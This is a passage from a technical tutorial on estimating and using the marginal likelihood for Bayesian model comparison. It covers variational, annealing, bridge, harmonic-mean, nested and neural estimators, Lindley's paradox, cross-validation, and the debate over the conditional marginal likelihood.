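&=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(D\mid\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})}_{\text{ELBO}}+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{posterior})
\end{aligned}$$

The last term can't be negative, so the ELBO is never above ln p(D). Software adjusts q to make the ELBO as high as possible, which also brings q as close to the posterior as its family allows. Here are four choices of q for the coin:

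| q | Expected log likelihood | KL from q to the prior | ELBO | KL from q to the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), the prior | −10.000 | 0 | −10.000 | 2.815 |
| Beta(4,2) | −7.000 | 0.362 | −7.362 | 0.177 |
| Beta(8,4), the posterior | −6.549 | 0.637 | −7.185 | 0 |
| Beta(80,40), too narrow | −6.174 | 1.732 | −7.906 | 0.721 |

Both KL divergences in the table compare distributions over the coin's bias. KL(q‖posterior) is the error of the approximation, and KL(q‖prior) is a penalty for moving away from the prior. A model's excess loss is also a KL divergence, but it compares the true distribution over data with the model's forecast. A model can therefore forecast badly even when q matches the posterior exactly.

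We can't calculate KL(q‖posterior) without knowing ln p(D), so we don't know how far the ELBO falls below ln p(D). This gap also differs between models, so one model can have a higher ELBO than another only because its posterior is easier to approximate.

Some estimates based on variational approximations aren't bounds. *Simulation-consistent Estimation of the Marginal Likelihood for Block Models* (2026) compares estimators for models that sort items into hidden groups, on a data set chosen to be difficult. Two variational estimators overestimated the log marginal likelihood by 6.77 and 6.08 nats. They use no random draws from the posterior, so repeating the posterior sampling 20 times left both errors unchanged.

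### Annealed importance sampling

Annealed importance sampling goes from the prior to the posterior in small steps. *Bayesian Inference for Gaussian Process Classifiers with Annealing and Pseudo-Marginal MCMC* (2013) describes the path as a sequence of distributions that mix the two ends. Starting from the prior, each distribution is proportional to the prior times the likelihood raised to a power β, which rises from 0 to 1. One run works as follows:

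1. Draw θ from the prior and set a weight to 1.
2. Raise β a little and multiply the weight by the likelihood of θ to the power of that increase.
3. Move θ at random with a few steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits values in proportion to a chosen distribution, here the current one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

The average weight over many runs estimates the marginal likelihood. According to *Accurate and Conservative Estimates of MRF Log-likelihood using Reverse Annealing* (2014), this estimate is unbiased for any number of steps, so its logarithm is again too low on average. *Differentiable Annealed Importance Sampling and the Perils of Gradient Noise* (2021) notes that the shortfall vanishes with infinitely many steps if the random moves are perfect. We can calculate the shortfall for the coin, assuming perfect moves.

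| Equal steps in β | Average log weight of one run | Shortfall in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.000 | 2.815 |
| 2 | −8.448 | 1.263 |
| 10 | −7.382 | 0.197 |
| 100 | −7.203 | 0.018 |

Running the path backwards, from the posterior to the prior, gives an estimate that is too high on average. With ten steps, the backward average for the coin is −7.037, so the forward and backward averages bracket the true value. The backward run needs an exact draw from the posterior. If we simulated the data ourselves, the θ that generated them is such a draw, and the gap between the forward and backward estimates measures how accurate the method is on that data set.

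### Bridge sampling

Bridge sampling uses two sets of draws, one from the posterior and one from a proposal distribution g that we can sample from and evaluate, usually a normal distribution fitted to posterior draws. Write f(θ) for the likelihood times the prior. For almost any function h,

$$Z=\frac{\mathbb{E}_g[f(\theta)\,h(\theta)]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}[g(\theta)\,h(\theta)]}$$

because the numerator is the integral of fgh and the denominator is the same integral divided by Z. The best h depends on Z, so the software starts with a guess and updates it until it stops changing. With l = f/g at each draw, and s₁ and s₂ for the shares of posterior and proposal draws, the update is

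$$Z_{\text{new}}=\frac{\text{average over proposal draws of }\;l/(s_1l+s_2Z)}{\text{average over posterior draws of }\;1/(s_1l+s_2Z)}$$

Fitting g on the draws used in the update adds bias, so most implementations set some aside for the fitting.

The method's reliability depends on how much the two sets of draws overlap. Micaletto shows that the method is equivalent to training a classifier to tell posterior draws from proposal draws. If the classifier hardly ever makes a mistake, the sets barely overlap and the estimate is unreliable. The number of draws needed is inversely proportional to the overlap, and Micaletto suggests distrusting a run if an effective count of overlapping draws is below ten.

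Bridge sampling software usually reports a standard error, but it can be far too small. Micaletto and Vehtari (2025), in *Bridge Sampling Diagnostics*, show that it can't exceed about 1.05 nats, however wrong the estimate is. If one draw dominates each of the two averages in the estimate, their estimated relative variances both reach their maximum of about 1, and the standard error of the logarithm becomes √ln(1 + 2) = 1.05. For one model of state votes, the reported standard error was about 1.0, while the standard deviation across repeated runs was 4.8. They recommend trusting the reported standard error only when it is below 0.3.

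A low standard error also doesn't show that the posterior draws are correct. If the sampler gives one peak too much weight, the estimate can be wrong even when every check based on variance looks fine. Micaletto's calibration test detected this error in experiments, but it can't detect an error that is constant across the region where the two sets overlap.

### The harmonic mean and its learned version

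Averaging one over the likelihood across posterior draws gives an estimate of 1/Z, because the likelihood cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}\left[\frac1{p(D\mid\theta)}\right]=\int\frac1{p(D\mid\theta)}\cdot\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{Z}\,d\theta=\frac1Z$$

This is the harmonic mean estimator, and it takes one line of code once we have posterior draws. For the coin it has infinite variance. Because the likelihood cancels, every bias from 0 to 1 contributes equally to the average, so biases below 0.1 account for a tenth of it. Only about one in 800,000 posterior draws falls in that range. Most runs contain no such draw, so they underestimate 1/Z and therefore the loss.

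The solution is to average φ(θ)/[p(D|θ)p(θ)] over posterior draws, where φ is a probability density we choose. The original estimator is the case where φ is the prior. *Machine learning assisted Bayesian model comparison* (2021) points out that if φ were the posterior, every term would equal 1/Z and the variance would be zero. φ also needs thinner tails than the posterior, so that rare draws don't dominate the average. For the coin, even a uniform φ between 0.6 and 0.8 gives a standard error of 0.03 nats from 1,000 independent draws.

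φ is hard to choose by hand when there are many parameters, so the learned version trains a model on posterior draws. *Learned harmonic mean estimation of the marginal likelihood with normalizing flows* (2023) uses normalizing flows, neural networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one. Hu and McEwen (2026), in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, describe how to narrow the trained flow to make its tails thin enough. They compared the learned estimator with nested sampling on a cosmology model under three priors. The two estimates differed by 0.32, 0.00 and 0.13 nats, while nested sampling's standard error was about 0.22. *Learned harmonic mean estimation of the marginal likelihood for multimodal posteriors* (2026) extends the method to posteriors with several peaks.

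### Nested sampling

Nested sampling turns the integral over all the parameters into an integral over one number, the fraction X of the prior whose likelihood is above a given level. It starts with a set of "live" points drawn from the prior, then repeats two steps:

1. Remove the point with the lowest likelihood and record that likelihood.
2. Replace it with a new draw from the part of the prior where the likelihood is higher.

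With m live points, each round shrinks X by a factor of about e^(−1/m). The estimate is the sum of the recorded likelihoods, each multiplied by the amount by which X shrank in that round. The standard error of its logarithm is about √(KL/m), where KL is the divergence of the posterior from the prior. For the coin with 500 live points, the standard error is 0.036 nats.

Nested sampling starts from the whole prior, so it can find separate peaks without a posterior sample. But Lovick and colleagues explain that the number of live points, the number of moves needed for each new draw and the KL divergence all grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The computation therefore grows with the cube of that number, and they consider the method infeasible beyond about 100 parameters.

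*Enhancing evidence estimation through informed probability density approximation* tests it against bridge sampling on problems with known answers. The proposal for bridge sampling was a product of densities fitted to pairs of correlated parameters. Each error below is the distance, in nats, between the true value and the average of 100 estimates.

| Problem | Parameters | Nested sampling error | Likelihood evaluations | Bridge sampling error | Likelihood evaluations |
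|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of peaks | 2 | 0.025 | 69,000 | 0.035 | 5,000 |
| Narrow spike on a plateau | 20 | 0.332 | 1.8 million | 0.051 | 5,000 |
| Two thin shells | 30 | 0.921 | 6.5 million | 0.074 | 5,000 |

The evaluation counts make bridge sampling look more efficient than it was, because it reused posterior draws from a nested sampling run. On the shells, nested sampling's estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.317 across runs, so repeating the runs wouldn't have revealed most of the error.

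The same work analyses GW150914, the first gravitational wave detected. Steppingstone sampling, which uses tempered distributions like those in annealed importance sampling, gave a log marginal likelihood 4.0 nats below nested sampling's, with a reported error of 0.12. The run used too few temperatures for steppingstone sampling to be accurate. Bridge sampling was within 0.25 nats of nested sampling, even when it used posterior draws from the same run.

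### Neural networks trained on simulations

All the methods above start again for each new data set. Neural estimators do most of the work in advance, by training on parameters and data simulated from the model. One approach, available in the software that Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) present in *BayesFlow 2*, trains a network to approximate the posterior and rearranges Bayes' rule:

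$$\ln p(D)\approx\ln p(D\mid\theta)+\ln p(\theta)-\ln q(\theta\mid D)$$

If q were the exact posterior, the estimate would be the same at every θ, so variation across θ shows some of the network's error. For example, if a network approximated the coin's posterior as Beta(7,4) instead of Beta(8,4), the estimate would be −7.427 at θ = 0.5 and −7.090 at θ = 0.7.

The larger risk is real data that look unlike the simulations, which is likely when one of the models is wrong. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares four neural methods in this situation. Two estimate the marginal likelihood from a learned posterior, and the other two learn the marginal likelihood or the models' posterior probabilities directly. The direct methods were much less accurate when the models were wrong. But the posterior network underestimated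 the log marginal likelihood, compared with bridge sampling, on real reaction times from 17 people. Further training on those data, to make its estimates vary less across θ, brought them into almost exact agreement with bridge sampling. This training requires a likelihood that we can calculate, and it helped less on data sets it did not include.

### Checking an estimate

A method's own standard error can miss most of its error, so it helps to run a second method that fails in a different way. Bridge sampling and the learned harmonic mean can both use the same posterior draws, so a peak missing from those draws would affect both. Nested sampling and annealed importance sampling start from the prior, which makes them a better check on either method.

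We can also run the code on a model with a known answer and about the same number of parameters. The exact log marginal likelihood for the fifty coins is −359.27, and the normal and regression models from earlier have formulas for any size. Passing an easy test doesn't guarantee accuracy on a harder posterior, so the test model's posterior should have the same difficulties as the real one, such as several peaks or heavy tails.

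Finally, the error has to be small compared with the gap between the models. Lovick and colleagues take one nat as the size at which errors start to affect decisions, but the coin example needs more accuracy because the fair coin leads the unknown-bias model by only 0.254 nats. BIC puts the lead at 0.329 and Laplace at 0.190, so both rank the models correctly. If two independent estimates each had a standard error of 0.3 nats, their difference would have a standard error of 0.42, too large to settle the ranking. The 4.0-nat discrepancy on GW150914 would change a Bayes factor 55-fold, enough to reverse a lead of 3 nats but not one of 50.

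## Choosing between the marginal likelihood and held-out loss

Even an exact marginal likelihood can be the wrong score for comparing models. Its negative log is the sum of a model's log losses from the first observation onwards, including losses on early predictions that depend almost entirely on the prior. Someone who wants to use a model after training may not care about those early losses. Held-out loss excludes them, and the two scores sometimes rank models in opposite orders.

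### Bayes factors

Write L_A and L_B for the total log losses of models A and B on the same data. The Bayes factor for A against B is

$$\frac{p(D\mid A)}{p(D\mid B)}=e^{L_B-L_A}$$

so a lead of 5 nats is a Bayes factor of 148. Multiplying the prior odds on A by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. In 1995 the statisticians Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery proposed a scale for reading Bayes factors that researchers still cite.

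| Bayes factor | Lead in nats | Kass and Raftery's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3.2 | 0 to 1.15 | Not worth more than a bare mention |
| 3.2 to 10 | 1.15 to 2.30 | Substantial |
| 10 to 100 | 2.30 to 4.61 | Strong |
| Over 100 | Over 4.61 | Decisive |

The fair coin's lead of 0.254 nats on HHTHHTHHTH belongs in the top row.

A Bayes factor shows which model, prior included, gave more probability to all the data observed, but that model may not be the one that will forecast best from now on. After the ten tosses, the unknown-bias model gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and the fair-coin model still gives 1/2. If the coin's bias is really 0.7, the unknown-bias model's expected loss on the eleventh toss is 0.613 nats, lower than the fair-coin model's 0.693, even though the Bayes factor favors the fair-coin model by 1.29 to 1. If the coin is fair, the unknown-bias model's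 expected loss is 0.752 nats, and the fair-coin model's is still 0.693.

Lotfi and colleagues distinguish testing a hypothesis, which means evaluating a prior, from choosing a trained model, which means evaluating a posterior. With a lot of data the distinction usually stops mattering. An ICLR Blogposts article explains that a model's average loss per observation over the whole data set approaches its loss on new data, because the early forecasts become a negligible share of the total. For a flexible model, however, this can take a very large amount of data.

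### Lindley's paradox

The two questions can conflict even in a simple normal model. Suppose 100 readings average 0.25 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the average is 0.1, so the average is z = 2.5 standard errors from zero. A conventional significance test gives a p-value of 0.012 and rejects the hypothesis that the true mean is zero.

Now compare two models. One fixes the mean at zero. The other has an unknown mean μ, with a normal prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of τ. Dividing the marginal likelihoods, using the earlier formula for a normal mean, gives the Bayes factor in favour of zero:

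$$\sqrt{1+\frac{n\tau^2}{\sigma^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2}\right)$$

| Prior standard deviation τ | Posterior for μ (mean ± standard deviation) | Bayes factor for zero | Probability of zero, from even prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.248 ± 0.0995 | 0.46 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.250 ± 0.1000 | 4.4 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.250 ± 0.1000 | 44 | 98% |

As the prior gets wider, the posterior hardly changes, so anyone who looked only at the estimate and its error bar would conclude that the prior doesn't matter. But the Bayes factor in favour of zero grows about tenfold each time the prior gets ten times wider, and the same readings go from mild evidence against zero to strong evidence for it. Dennis Lindley drew attention to this conflict in 1957. *The Lindley paradox* describes a case where a test rejects the zero hypothesis at the 95% level while the hypothesis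 has a posterior probability of 95%. Maurice Bartlett added that if τ grows without limit, no observed average, however far from zero, is enough to favour the model with an unknown mean.

The chain rule shows which readings the loss comes from. If the first reading is 0.25, the model with τ = 100, which forecast it with a standard deviation of about 100, loses 5.52 nats on it, while the model with τ = 1 loses 1.28. Over the other 99 readings together, the two differ by only 0.33 nats. One reading is enough to correct the wide prior, but the marginal likelihood still includes the loss on that reading.

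Whether this is a defect depends on what the prior was meant to express. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 100 gives means between −1 and 1 a probability of only 0.8%. If someone believed that, an average of 0.25 should surprise them, and the Bayes factor should penalize their model for it. Lotfi and colleagues take this view and don't consider sensitivity to the prior a drawback. But people usually choose τ = 100 because they don't know the mean, not because they expect it to be enormous, and the Bayes factor then tests a belief they don't hold.

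### Checking how much the prior matters

The obvious precaution is to recompute the Bayes factor under other reasonable priors. For a slow model this used to mean running the whole calculation again each time. There is a shortcut, which uses draws from the posterior under the original prior p₀. For a new prior p₁, the ratio of the marginal likelihoods is

$$\frac{Z_1}{Z_0}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{post}}\left[\frac{p_1(\theta)}{p_0(\theta)}\right]$$

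because the likelihood is the same under both priors. In the normal example, going from τ = 1 to τ = 100 makes the prior density about a hundred times lower everywhere the posterior has any weight. The average ratio is 0.0104, which turns a Bayes factor of 0.46 into 44.

Hu and McEwen build a method for harder problems on the same ratios. They resample the existing posterior draws in proportion to the ratios, which gives approximate draws from the new posterior, and then apply the learned harmonic mean estimator to those. The method needs no further likelihood evaluations. Two checks decide whether to trust the result:

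1. If a few draws carry most of the weight, the old posterior doesn't cover the new one. Hu and McEwen fit a curve to the largest weights, and if its shape parameter exceeds 0.7, they recommend running the model again from scratch.
2. If the resampled draws are worth less than 95% of the original number, they recommend retraining the estimator's neural network, which takes minutes.

In a ten-parameter test with a known answer, the estimates were good for every prior except the narrowest, which was narrower than the likelihood, and the first check detected that failure. They also tried the method on a cosmological quantity r, the strength of primordial gravitational waves relative to density variations. Changing the prior from uniform in the logarithm of r between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 to uniform in r between 0 and 1 lowered the log marginal likelihood from about −1432.4 to −1435.4, so the choice between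 two neutral-sounding priors changed any Bayes factor for this model by a factor of 20. Resampling took 0.16 hours of processor time, compared with 1,056 hours for a new run, so there is little reason to report a Bayes factor under only one prior.

The models themselves also have a prior, separate from the one on their parameters. In *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control*, Gloeckler, Manzano-Patrón and colleagues (2026) remark that the marginal likelihood penalises complexity in a way that depends on the parameter prior, which may not suit the task. They train a network to choose among huge families of simulators built from optional components. After training, the user can adjust λ, the prior probability that any given component is present. At λ = 0.1, each extra component lowers a model's log prior probability by ln 9, or 2.2 nats, in addition to any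 penalty for its parameters. In one curve-fitting example, a low λ gave an equation with two components and a high λ one with nine. Both fitted the data about equally well, but the more complex models were less certain and strayed further outside the range of the data. Changing λ changes the prior odds but not any model's marginal likelihood, so it can't repair a badly chosen parameter prior.

### The marginal likelihood as cross-validation

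Most people outside Bayesian statistics choose models by cross-validation. They hold out some of the data, train on the rest, score the forecasts on the held-out part, and repeat with other splits. Leave-p-out cross-validation uses every possible way of holding out p observations. Write CV_p for the resulting average log loss per held-out observation. Fong and Holmes prove that, for a model that doesn't depend on the order of the data,

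$$-\ln p(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid M)=\sum_{p=1}^{n}\mathrm{CV}_p$$

The proof uses order invariance. The losses of the successive forecasts add up to the same total for every ordering of the data, so this total equals its average over all orderings. In a random ordering, the forecast made after n − p observations is based on a random training set of that size and scored on a random one of the remaining p observations. Its average loss is therefore CV_p.

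For the unknown-bias model on our ten tosses, the terms are:

| Tosses used for training | Tosses held out, p | Average loss per held-out toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.733 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.727 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.723 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.719 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.714 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.710 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.706 |

The unknown-bias model's losses add up to 7.185, as they should. The fair coin's loss is 0.693 in every row, which on these tosses is lower than the unknown-bias model's loss at every training size above zero. Here cross-validation and the marginal likelihood both favor the fair coin.

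The identity shows that the marginal likelihood is a very thorough form of cross-validation, covering all 2ⁿ − 1 possible test sets in a single integral. The drawback is that it gives every training size equal weight, including zero. Fong and Holmes observe that a tenth of the terms score forecasts trained on less than 5% of the data on average. The term with p = n uses no training data, so it measures only how well the prior was chosen.

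### Scoring only after a training phase

Fong and Holmes illustrate the danger with 100 points scattered around a straight line with an intercept of 1 and a slope of 0.5. They compare a constant, a line and a quadratic, and vary the prior variance of the slope and the quadratic coefficient. This table shows the log marginal likelihoods, where higher is better.

| Prior variance | Constant | Line (correct) | Quadratic |
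|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −158.82 | −155.57 | −156.12 |
| 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| 10,000 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |

With the widest prior, the constant model's log marginal likelihood is 2 nats higher than the correct model's, a Bayes factor of about seven. Raising the prior variance from 1 to 10,000 makes the prior 100 times wider, which lowers the log marginal likelihood by up to ln 100 = 4.6 nats per coefficient. It falls by 4.55 nats for the line and by 9.13 for the quadratic, which has two such coefficients.

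Their remedy is to train on part of the data before scoring starts, which drops the early terms, and to average over many random splits. When they trained on half the points and scaled the scores up to 100 points, the widest prior gave −153.21 for the constant, −149.68 for the line and −150.08 for the quadratic, so the line, which was the correct model, scored highest. With a prior variance of 0.1, the line had scored −149.55, so increasing the variance 100,000-fold lowered its score by 0.13 nats.

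The quantity being averaged is the conditional marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the later part of the data after updating on the earlier part. In log loss it is a subtraction:

$$-\ln p(x_m,\dots,x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{m-1},M)=L(x_1,\dots,x_n)-L(x_1,\dots,x_{m-1})$$

On the ten tosses in their original order, the unknown-bias model has a log loss of 3.401 nats on the first five and 3.784 on the last five. This split depends on the order of the tosses, although the total does not, so Fong and Holmes, and also Lotfi and colleagues, suggest averaging over random orders. In the 1990s, James Berger and Luis Pericchi had already used a small training sample to turn an improper prior into a proper one, and they called the resulting ratio of marginal likelihoods an intrinsic Bayes factor.

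For the normal readings with z = 2.5, training on a random half and scoring the other half puts the unknown-mean model just under 1 nat ahead, whichever of the three priors we start from. That removes Lindley's paradox. It also removes something that the full marginal likelihood was doing, as *The Lindley paradox* helps to show. It works out how far the average must lie from zero before each score favours the unknown-mean model, assuming a vague prior. If t readings go into training and the remaining n − t are scored, the threshold is

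$$|z|>\sqrt{1+\left(1+\tfrac1\nu\right)\ln(1+\nu)},\qquad \nu=\frac{n-t}{t}$$

We can turn each threshold into a false-alarm rate, the chance of choosing the unknown mean when the true mean is exactly zero.

| Score, for 100 readings | Threshold for z | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Train on 99, score 1 | 1.42 | 16% |
| Train on 50, score 50 | 1.54 | 12% |
| Train on 10, score 90 | 1.89 | 6% |
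| BIC | 2.15 | 3% |
| Bayes factor, τ = 1 | 2.16 | 3% |
| Bayes factor, τ = 10 | 3.03 | 0.2% |
| Bayes factor, τ = 100 | 3.72 | 0.02% |

More data doesn't lower the false-alarm rates in the top three rows as long as the training share stays the same. Leave-one-out cross-validation picks the needless parameter about 16% of the time with a hundred readings or a million, whereas the false-alarm rates of BIC and the Bayes factors shrink towards zero. This barely matters for forecasting, because a needless parameter does almost no harm once the data have pinned it close to zero, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to publish the claim that the mean isn't zero.

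BIC's choice of model can depend on how the data are grouped. If we average the 100 readings in pairs and count the results as 50 readings, the overall average and its standard error stay the same, but the threshold drops from 2.15 to 1.98 standard errors. If the average were 2.05 standard errors from zero, BIC would then switch from one model to the other.

### Experiments on larger models

Lotfi and colleagues make the most sustained case against using the marginal likelihood to pick trained models. In their cleanest experiment, the marginal likelihood can be computed without approximation. They generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies. The coefficients of frequency d had a standard deviation of 1/d², so the high-frequency waves were tiny. They then compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only the lowest three, giving every coefficient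 a prior standard deviation of 1.

The nine-frequency model contains the truth and fitted the curve much better. Yet its log marginal likelihood was 28.9 and the three-frequency model's was 53.8, a Bayes factor of more than ten billion in favour of the worse forecaster. (The values are positive because the densities exceed 1.) After about 50 points, the nine-frequency model forecast the next point better, but the marginal likelihood didn't favour it until n = 297. The cause is the same as in Lindley's paradox, with more parameters. The prior gives fast waves the same expected size as slow ones, so the larger model's first forecasts are far too spread out, and it needs hundreds of good forecasts to make up the loss. The conditional marginal likelihood, computed by training on 85 points and scoring the rest, favoured the nine-frequency model.

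When Lotfi and colleagues gave the nine-frequency model a prior standard deviation of 1/d², it forecast about as well as the small model on little data and about as well as the original nine-frequency model on more. It also had the best marginal likelihood and the best conditional marginal likelihood. The problem was therefore the original prior, not the number of frequencies. The marginal likelihood correctly penalized that prior, but it didn't show which model would forecast best after training.

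In the most disputed experiment, Lotfi and colleagues trained 25 neural networks of different depths and widths to classify images from the CIFAR datasets, and estimated each network's marginal likelihood with the Laplace approximation. They repeated this for several widths of the prior on the weights. With a narrow prior, networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate on new images. With wide priors the correlation turned negative, though accuracy barely changed. The conditional score correlated positively with accuracy at every prior width.

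Tuning the width of the prior separately for each layer restored a positive correlation. Tuning one width for the whole network did so only for some kinds of network. The theory doesn't specify how many widths to tune, so a practitioner would need held-out data to decide, and could then use that data to choose the model directly. The experiment also can't separate the marginal likelihood's faults from those of the Laplace approximation, which penalises parameters heavily in large networks, so the nine-frequency example is better evidence for the general claim.

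### Does training fast mean generalising well?

*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) was one target of the criticism. It showed that a measure of training speed can estimate the marginal likelihood in linear models, and reported encouraging signs that the same idea works for neural networks. The method is appealing in practice because training a network already produces the losses it uses.

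Lotfi and colleagues object that a model can learn faster and still have a lower marginal likelihood. For example, the wide prior in Lindley's paradox has a loss of 5.52 nats on the first reading and an ordinary loss on the second. That is a bigger improvement than the narrow prior's, but the wide prior's total loss is still higher. They add that a model that learns faster may not end up better. When they trained six networks on 250 to 45,000 images, GoogLeNet did better than ResNet-18 on small training sets but worse on large ones.

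Much of this depends on what "speed" means. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) keeps the original claim and measures speed as the area under the learning curve. With that definition and fully Bayesian forecasts, the link to the marginal likelihood follows from the chain rule. The link fails if speed means the number of observations a model needs before its forecasts become good, because two models can start from very different losses. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) agrees with the objection on this point. Being fast under either definition doesn't guarantee good forecasts after training. Later work by Ru and colleagues found that adding up the losses from only the last few passes through the training data works better for judging those forecasts. This again drops the early terms.

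### The 2024 critique and the reply

A 2024 critique of the conditional marginal likelihood, published in ICLR Blogposts, starts from how it differs from an ordinary held-out loss. The conditional marginal likelihood scores the held-out points jointly, so the model is updated on each point before it predicts the next, whereas an ordinary held-out loss fixes the model after training and scores each point separately.

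Lotfi and colleagues give an example with two held-out outcomes and a posterior of two equally likely parameter settings. One setting gives the first outcome a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.9, and the other does the reverse. Scored separately, each outcome has an average probability of 0.5, so the product is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39 nats. Scored jointly, the pair has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 under either setting, so the loss is 2.41 nats. *Evaluating model ensembles* describes the same difference in terms of whether probabilities are averaged over parameters before or after they are multiplied across test points. An ensemble can make sensible forecasts for each point and still imply a correlation between points that the data contradict.

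The critique's author found that the code behind one of the image-classifier plots averaged the forecasts point by point, so the plot in the first version of the paper showed an ordinary held-out loss mislabeled as the conditional marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues fixed the code and reran the experiment. The corrected score still correlated positively with accuracy.

The critique then compared the two versions and concluded that the mislabelled quantity, the held-out loss of forecasts averaged over the posterior, had tracked accuracy better than the real conditional marginal likelihood. It also reported that the corrected scores for many networks almost matched the held-out loss of a single trained network. That would happen if the 20 posterior samples were too similar to capture how one held-out point should change the forecast of another. These comparisons were made by eye from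 plots in two versions of a paper, so they are suggestive at best.

In their reply, written in 2022 and aimed mostly at a first draft of the critique, Lotfi and colleagues made these points:

- The bug affected a single panel of one figure, and the corrected panel supports the same conclusion.
- Almost all their other experiments used exact calculations, including the one with nine frequencies.
- Raising the number of posterior samples from 20 to 100 made little difference.
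- They never meant the conditional score to replace cross-validation, only to show that a small change to the marginal likelihood brings it closer to forecasting performance.

They also reported that the held-out loss correlated worse than their score, but as the critique notes, that comparison used a single trained network without averaging. In the later text of their paper, they say that the averaged held-out loss does about as well as the conditional marginal likelihood.

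The critique has the stronger case on the narrow question of how to pick a finished classifier. Nobody has shown that the conditional marginal likelihood improves on an ordinary held-out loss with averaged forecasts, and the ordinary loss is easier to compute. The bug doesn't affect the broader claim about the full marginal likelihood. The critique agrees with that claim and states that the marginal likelihood is rarely the right choice for model selection.

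It also describes a regression with 64 inputs and three models, all wrong to different degrees, in which the marginal likelihood failed to identify the best forecaster. The conditional version, trained on half of the available data, identified it only after 400 of the 500 points had arrived. When models improve at different rates, the best model at one sample size may not be the best at another, and no score computed on small data can reveal this in advance.

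### The case for the marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood has no good alternative for hypothesis testing. When the rival theories are fixed in advance and their priors are meaningful, as with general relativity and the rival accounts of Mercury's orbit, we want to know which theory gave the data the highest probability before being fitted to them, not how well each would forecast afterwards.

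The marginal likelihood is also good at recognising constraints. Training by maximum likelihood never favours a constraint, because the unconstrained model can always fit at least as well. Held-out loss barely differs between the two. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, a model that has to learn the bias averages only about 0.00005 nats more loss on the next toss than the fair-coin model, so no realistic held-out test could separate them. But if exactly 5,000 of the tosses landed heads, the Bayes factor for the fair coin is 80. Lotfi and colleagues mention the same advantage in finding how many dimensions the data really occupy, where maximum likelihood always picks the largest number available, and in learning that an image classifier should ignore rotation.

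The marginal likelihood's biggest practical success is tuning Gaussian processes. These models have a few settings, such as the length-scale, which determines how quickly the function can vary. Because the log marginal likelihood has a formula, software can follow its gradient without a held-out set. Although Lotfi and colleagues criticize the marginal likelihood, they call this the standard procedure and say that it works much better than ordinary cross-validation.

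Tuning the prior to maximize the marginal likelihood brings back the risk of overfitting, because the prior is then chosen using the data, and a flexible enough prior will overfit them. Lotfi and colleagues replaced the constant mean of a Gaussian process with a small neural network and tuned the network on 50 points. The tuned model fitted those points closely but made confident, wrong forecasts beyond them. The complexity penalty in the Gaussian process formula, ½ ln|C|, didn't prevent this because it depends on the covariance and not the mean.

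The conditional marginal likelihood seems to do better than the full one when a model has thousands of settings and little data. In deep kernel learning, a neural network processes the inputs before they reach a Gaussian process, and the network's weights all count as settings. Lotfi and colleagues tuned such a model to estimate head poses from photographs and tested it on new people. Its mean squared error was 0.066 when they maximized the conditional marginal likelihood and 0.12 when they maximized the full one. The standard errors over ten runs were 0.08 and 0.04, so that result alone is weak evidence, but they saw the same pattern in regression tasks with few training points. Neither score prevents overfitting, since maximizing the conditional one still fits the settings to the held-out data.

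*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* gives a theoretical defence of the marginal likelihood, arguing that a high value guarantees good performance on new data. The argument uses PAC-Bayes theorems, which bound a model's expected loss using its training loss and the distance between posterior and prior. The review calls the debate "far from concluded" and recommends more research on the marginal likelihood.

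The guarantee is real but weaker than it sounds. The version that Lotfi and colleagues quote covers models whose loss per observation lies between two limits, a and b. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of a parameter drawn from the posterior is at most

$$a+\frac{b-a}{1-e^{a-b}}\Big[1-e^{a}\big(p(D\mid M)\,\delta\big)^{1/n}\Big]$$

For a coin model with a uniform prior on biases from 0.1 to 0.9, the loss per toss lies between 0.105 and 2.303 nats. If 700 of 1,000 tosses are heads, the bound at 95% confidence is 1.10 nats per toss. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has a loss of only 0.693, whatever the data. The bound also applies to single draws from the posterior, not to the averaged forecast that a Bayesian would use, and it requires a model fixed before the data arrive. Comparing k models weakens the bound by a term that grows like ln k, and tuning a continuous setting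 on the data invalidates it.

### Matching the score to the purpose

| Purpose | Score to use | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Testing theories with meaningful priors | Bayes factor | Recompute under other reasonable priors |
| Deciding whether a constraint holds, such as a zero effect or a symmetry | Bayes factor | The width of the prior on the alternative |
| Forecasting from the first observation and updating throughout | Marginal likelihood | That every model forecast the same data |
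| Picking a trained model that will stay fixed | Held-out loss of averaged forecasts, scored point by point | Its standard error, and a fresh test set if there were many candidates |
| Picking a trained model that will keep learning in use | Conditional marginal likelihood | Several random orders, if order carries no information |
| Tuning a few settings of a Gaussian process | Marginal likelihood | Held-out loss afterwards |
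| Tuning thousands of settings on little data | Conditional marginal likelihood | Data that played no part in the tuning |
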